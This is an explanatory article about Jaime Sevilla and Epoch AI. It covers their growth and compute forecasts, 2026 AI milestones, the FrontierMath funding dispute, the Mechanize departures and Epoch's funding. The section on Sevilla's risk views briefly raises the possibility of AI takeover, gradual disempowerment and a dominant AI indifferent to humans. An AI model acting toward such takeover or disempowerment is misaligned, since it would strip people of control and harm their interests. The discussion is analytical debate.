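Sevilla had already co-authored a paper presenting a formal model of these effects. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) treats AI and the economy as a feedback loop. Investment buys compute, which makes AI more capable, and more capable AI automates more tasks. This raises output and leaves more money to invest. According to Epoch AI's summary, the main result suggests very large investments in AI followed by fast economic growth.

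The default settings produce very high growth forecasts. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* singled out a forecast that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027, compared with normal growth of about 3%. That year is less than a month away, and there is no sign of growth anywhere near 23%.

Edelman objected mainly to how GATE treats investors. In the model, they weigh the probabilities and commit huge sums early if the expected payoff justifies it. Edelman thought real investors were more cautious and spent about ten times the industry's current revenue, with each further tenfold expansion taking a year longer than the last. Sevilla agreed that this caution was hard to build into a model that assumes scaling will continue. Wiblin's figures fit Edelman's version fairly well. In mid-2026, AI revenue was a little over $50 billion a year, and the largest cloud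 companies were investing about $600 billion.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, also called some of its assumptions controversial, including those about how quickly the economy can adjust. But he thought writing them down was valuable because it gave people "a starting point to argue about". That seems the right way to use GATE, because it shows how one assumption leads to another but its dates deserve little weight.

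### Algorithmic progress

Compute is only one source of progress, because researchers also find methods that need less of it. Sevilla and his colleagues measured this using a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss, or how badly it predicts text:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, and researchers fit the other constants to data. Sevilla's team treated better algorithms as multipliers on N and D that grow each year. They fitted 14 versions of the formula to published models and chose one partly by intuition. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

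Sevilla told AXRP that the weak point is the assumption that an improvement helps small and large models equally. He called this problem "the bane of my existence". For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, may beat older designs only at large scale.

His timelines depend even more on whether algorithmic progress is limited by ideas or by compute. If ideas are scarce, AI that can do research could bring rapid improvement, but if researchers mostly wait for chips to test their ideas, a million AI researchers would have to wait too. Sevilla leans towards compute, partly because people at AI companies had told him that they avoided hiring more researchers who would compete for the same chips. In 2025 Sevilla and Edelman both thought that algorithmic progress depended closely on compute, so a slowdown in one would slow the other. Edelman added that if they were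 wrong, automating AI research would lead to superintelligence almost immediately.

The evidence doesn't settle this. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, concluded that the data and assumptions behind the debate are weaker than most people realise, and called for experiments.

Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, has since added another reason for doubt in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell points out that no number of extra engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Two teams doing the same research achieve little more than one, so extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Some experiments also have to wait for earlier ones.

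Trammell considers three cases. If the ability to run research in parallel improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual prediction of an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still comes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell still thinks an explosion is probable, and notes that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people.

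### Economists and the AI Futures Project

Some economists expect far less than Sevilla does. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) cites Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% in total to US GDP over ten years. This is mainly because he thinks companies will find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks in that time, and will save only part of the cost of each. Under Sevilla's rule, automating the same 5% would add about five percentage points of growth, because the rule treats the automated work as nearly free. They disagree more about how many tasks will be automated, since Sevilla expects AI to be able to do all cognitive work within about ten to twenty years.

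*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a much faster path. In it, AI takes over first the coding and then the research at a leading AI company during 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. This happens mainly because each generation of AI speeds up the research that produces the next one. Sevilla, by contrast, expects the supply of compute to hold AI research back.

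### The forecast against events

In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the AI model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Fourteen months before the announcement, Edelman had said that an AI solution to the Riemann hypothesis within five years would not be surprising.

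Sevilla had also expected people to steer the AI, and Alpöge did. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof came sooner than Sevilla had forecast. He had associated this ability with a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, 200 times the largest one known today. Companies may have larger models that they haven't disclosed, but probably none trained with close to that much compute, so he seems to have overestimated how much was needed.

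AI revenue is also ahead of Sevilla's forecast. He had expected it to reach several hundred billion dollars by 2030, but in July 2026 Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined annual rate of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that capabilities had accelerated on three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning models.

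All this makes earlier dates for full cognitive automation more plausible, but mathematics is a favourable test because computers can check proofs, which lets developers train models on huge numbers of attempts. Wiblin found that AI still struggled with messier work such as running a shop, which is roughly the kind of remaining task that Sevilla expected to take longest to automate.

The latest evidence concerns pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times faster. Under standard scaling laws, by contrast, the same proportional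 increase in compute brings a smaller and smaller improvement as a model grows, because the loss gets closer to E.

If better algorithms caused the jump without a matching increase in compute, that would be strong evidence against Sevilla's view that compute limits algorithmic progress. But the LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), argues for a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. That would fit Sevilla's prediction that OpenAI would return to larger runs after GPT-5, and the fast improvement would end once the company had caught up. The data cover too few months to tell. Loss also doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, as Anthropic's Jared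 Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Sevilla has not published a new timeline with Epoch AI since the 2025 podcast. His Epoch AI articles in 2026 are about the finances of AI companies and the shortage of compute.

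## What does Sevilla say about AI risk, and how independent is Epoch AI?

In a short series of posts on X in April 2025, Sevilla put the chance that AI turns out bad for humans overall at 15% and said he still wants it to arrive sooner. The 15% is not an estimate of the risk of extinction or of an AI takeover, and he gave no separate figure for either.

He wrote that he was not very worried about a violent takeover. He worried more about a small group gaining too much power, and about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over the work that made them necessary. He also doubted that anyone would robustly align AI (make it reliably act on human values).

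That seems to imply a much higher number than 15%. Sevilla gave part of his reasoning in a forum exchange about whether people could end up like retirement home residents, who have almost no power. He replied that the residents are safe because people outside care about them, so what matters is whether some powerful AIs will care about humans once humans are obsolete. He thought it possible but unlikely that the AI that pulled ahead would be indifferent to them.

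Sevilla wanted governments to treat AI as a general-purpose technology that many groups develop and society adopts gradually. He opposed export controls and treating AI like military technology.

He also said he would refuse a 100-year delay that cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knows would probably be dead by then, but would seriously consider one that cut the risk a hundredfold. A hundredfold cut would bring 15% down to 0.15%, so the two offers differ by less than one percentage point. He was probably using the numbers loosely to say that he cares a great deal about people alive today. He added that he didn't think the world faced this choice, and that it wasn't his place to make it for everyone.

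He wrote that he "selfishly" wanted his friends and family to benefit, and that ten years could make a big difference to his older relatives. Some critics concluded that he hardly cares about existential risk, which seems too strong for someone who gives a 15% chance of a bad outcome. Others objected that people whose work affects everyone shouldn't favour their own families. His defenders replied that faster AI can't help his relatives without helping everyone else alive, so he is favouring living people over future generations. This is mostly right, although older people have more reason than children to accept the risks of faster AI.

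Sevilla's views have changed, but it is hard to tell by how much. In 2023, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking network on global catastrophic risks that he helped to coordinate, planned to engage with the EU's negotiations on regulating large AI models. By January 2025 he was calling a slowdown of AI development a mistake, though nothing cited here shows that he had ever supported one. That April he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had co-founded Epoch AI to get more evidence on AI risk and had become more sceptical of the risk as he learned more. He stressed that these opinions were his own and that his staff held many others.

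### Evidence for people who disagree

Epoch AI itself takes no side on whether faster AI progress is good. Sevilla wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the organization would work on projects that speed up or slow down AI as long as their main purpose was to inform the public. It makes no policy recommendations, though it may point out a policy's consequences. Its staff can argue for any position under their own names.

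This is narrower than the original aim. In *Announcing Epoch*, the 2022 post that introduced the organisation, the founders said they wanted to clarify when and how developers would build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They were also working closely with Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's current mission statement, *Making sense of AI*, promises research that is neutral to any agenda.

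Sevilla told Henshall that he wanted to do for AI what the economist William Nordhaus had done for climate change, which was to lay the basis for rigorous study and evidence-based action. The comparison suits Epoch AI's modelling better than its neutrality, since Nordhaus has openly argued for carbon taxes. Sevilla gave a better example of that neutrality on the forum. The AI 2027 scenario and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, both rely heavily on Epoch AI's work, and he disagrees with both.

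### Compute thresholds

Governments use the data too. According to Henshall, the Dutch government cited Epoch AI in its plans for generative AI, as did an international AI safety report that the UK government commissioned. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, called the database invaluable to policymakers setting compute thresholds, but his endorsement isn't independent because he was part of Epoch AI's founding group.

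A compute threshold applies stricter rules to any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the obligations for such models have applied since August 2025. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

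Epoch AI's measurements show a problem with fixed compute thresholds. When compute grows 5× a year, the largest training runs go from the EU's threshold to Biden's in about 17 months, so a rule written for a few exceptional models soon covers many. Sevilla said that keeping the scope of such a rule limited means raising the threshold, and gave this as an example of what Epoch AI can say without taking sides.

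The other difficulty is that outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above a threshold. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-4, for example, ranges from below the EU's threshold to above Biden's. The estimates are good enough for choosing a threshold, but regulators need the developers' own figures to enforce it.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI's claim to neutrality suffered most over FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini then scored less than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, which it had not publicly mentioned before.

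A contractor for Epoch AI then complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and to avoid even emailing each other about the problems. Many people had assumed that no AI company would see the answers.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. On 23 January 2025, Besiroglu and Sevilla gave a fuller account in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission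 to share the problems with anyone else.

The new account also made Epoch AI look worse in one respect. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company in public, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, so Epoch AI was responsible for not telling them.

Besiroglu had also said OpenAI hadn't seen the holdout set. But Epoch AI was still finishing it, so nobody could yet use it to check o3's score independently.

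Critics complained that contributors who might have refused to help OpenAI build better models never got the choice. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but a participant in the LessWrong discussion *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* pointed out that this left other uses open. For example, OpenAI could use the problems to check whether a system for grading a model's reasoning worked, and then use that system in training. Critics also argued that a company learns much more from testing itself on a hard benchmark every day than from getting a single score at the end.

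People at OpenAI denied training on FrontierMath or using it to guide the development of o3. This is plausible because o3 appeared only weeks after the benchmark. But Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's test, and its own results later differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives possible reasons for the difference, including that OpenAI may have given the model more computing power or tested it on a different selection of problems.

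In the January statement, Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. In June 2025, Sevilla also promised that Epoch AI would own its future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access to them. He admitted that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath scores. OpenAI still has that access, and Epoch AI now discloses it alongside the results.

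The benchmark also contained many mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, which is 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI deserves credit for publishing this, but by then people had been quoting scores from the flawed test for a year and a half.

### The departures to Mechanize

In April 2025, Besiroglu and two other Epoch AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced a start-up called Mechanize. It planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data so that AI could learn to do people's jobs, and it eventually aimed to automate the whole economy. Sevilla later wrote that Besiroglu had left with three other employees, so at least one person besides the founders also left.

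Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the plan drew widespread criticism. People concerned about AI safety complained more specifically that donors who wanted to make AI safer had paid for Epoch AI's research, and that its staff had used the skills, reputation and perhaps results they gained there to speed AI up. One commenter noted that in early 2023 Epoch AI was raising money to fund its work until September 2025. If its outlook had changed in the meantime, donors might have been paying for work they no longer supported.

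Some of this criticism has good replies. Mechanize's founders had been openly sceptical of the usual arguments about AI risk, and the donors had paid for research that Epoch AI did publish. Nobody produced clear evidence that Mechanize was using anything that belonged to Epoch AI. Sevilla wrote in *What is Epoch?* that incubating companies was not Epoch AI's purpose, but that it was natural for staff with different beliefs to leave and act on them. He gave the opposite example of Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder of Epoch AI, who left to start the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. He added that Epoch AI may negotiate a fair price with staff who want to make money from work they did there. He didn't say whether it had done so with Mechanize.

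His reply doesn't address the timing. All three founders co-authored the GATE model, which came out on 21 March 2025 and suggested that very large investments in AI would pay off. Within weeks they were starting a company that would benefit if investors believed this. That doesn't make the model wrong, and its assumptions are public, but readers had good reason to want to know about the founders' plans.

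### Who pays Epoch AI

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists grants from it totaling about $47.8 million since June 2022, or about 96% of the total for listed donations with a stated amount. These grants include $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving gave $8.5 million in the month Mechanize launched, and made its largest grant 18 months later. Smaller donors include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Aschenbrenner, who paid for a pilot of a new benchmark.

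Epoch AI also sells research, model evaluations and advice. Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch AI's 2025 report on what AI might look like in 2030 and has also paid for model evaluations. Other clients include OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, the UK government and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. The EU AI Office is also a client. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so Epoch AI advises both a regulator and companies it regulates. Some clients receive private reports, and Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* advertises a retainer service that answers questions within 24 hours.

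Epoch AI doesn't publish what these clients pay, though it says most of its funding comes from grants and donations. It asks for full editorial control over anything it publishes. It also lists its contracts, but may leave out those under $30,000.

Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and chip companies. It reasons that if AI booms, its work will matter more and it will have more money to do it. But this gives Epoch AI a financial stake in the growth it forecasts, and a forecast that investors take seriously can affect the prices of the shares it holds.

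### How far to trust the findings

There are reasons not to treat Epoch AI as impartial, even if nobody has faked any data. Clients can influence which questions it studies and what it keeps private, and with FrontierMath it kept a client's secret from the people doing the work. Its chief executive wants AI to advance faster, several of its researchers left to speed AI up, and it profits if AI shares rise.

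Epoch AI's main donor, however, is known for worrying about AI risk, which puts pressure on Epoch AI in the opposite direction from most of its corporate clients. It has also published results unflattering to a paying client. xAI paid it to test Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model scored 2% on the hardest FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and reported the score along with the technical faults that may have lowered it.

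The best protection is that outsiders can repeat much of the work. Anyone can multiply Llama 3.1's parameters by its tokens and check the answer, whoever paid for the calculation. Outsiders can't check private benchmarks this way, so FrontierMath scores need more caution, especially for OpenAI's models. Readers can check the arithmetic in long-range forecasts but have to take some of the judgement on trust.
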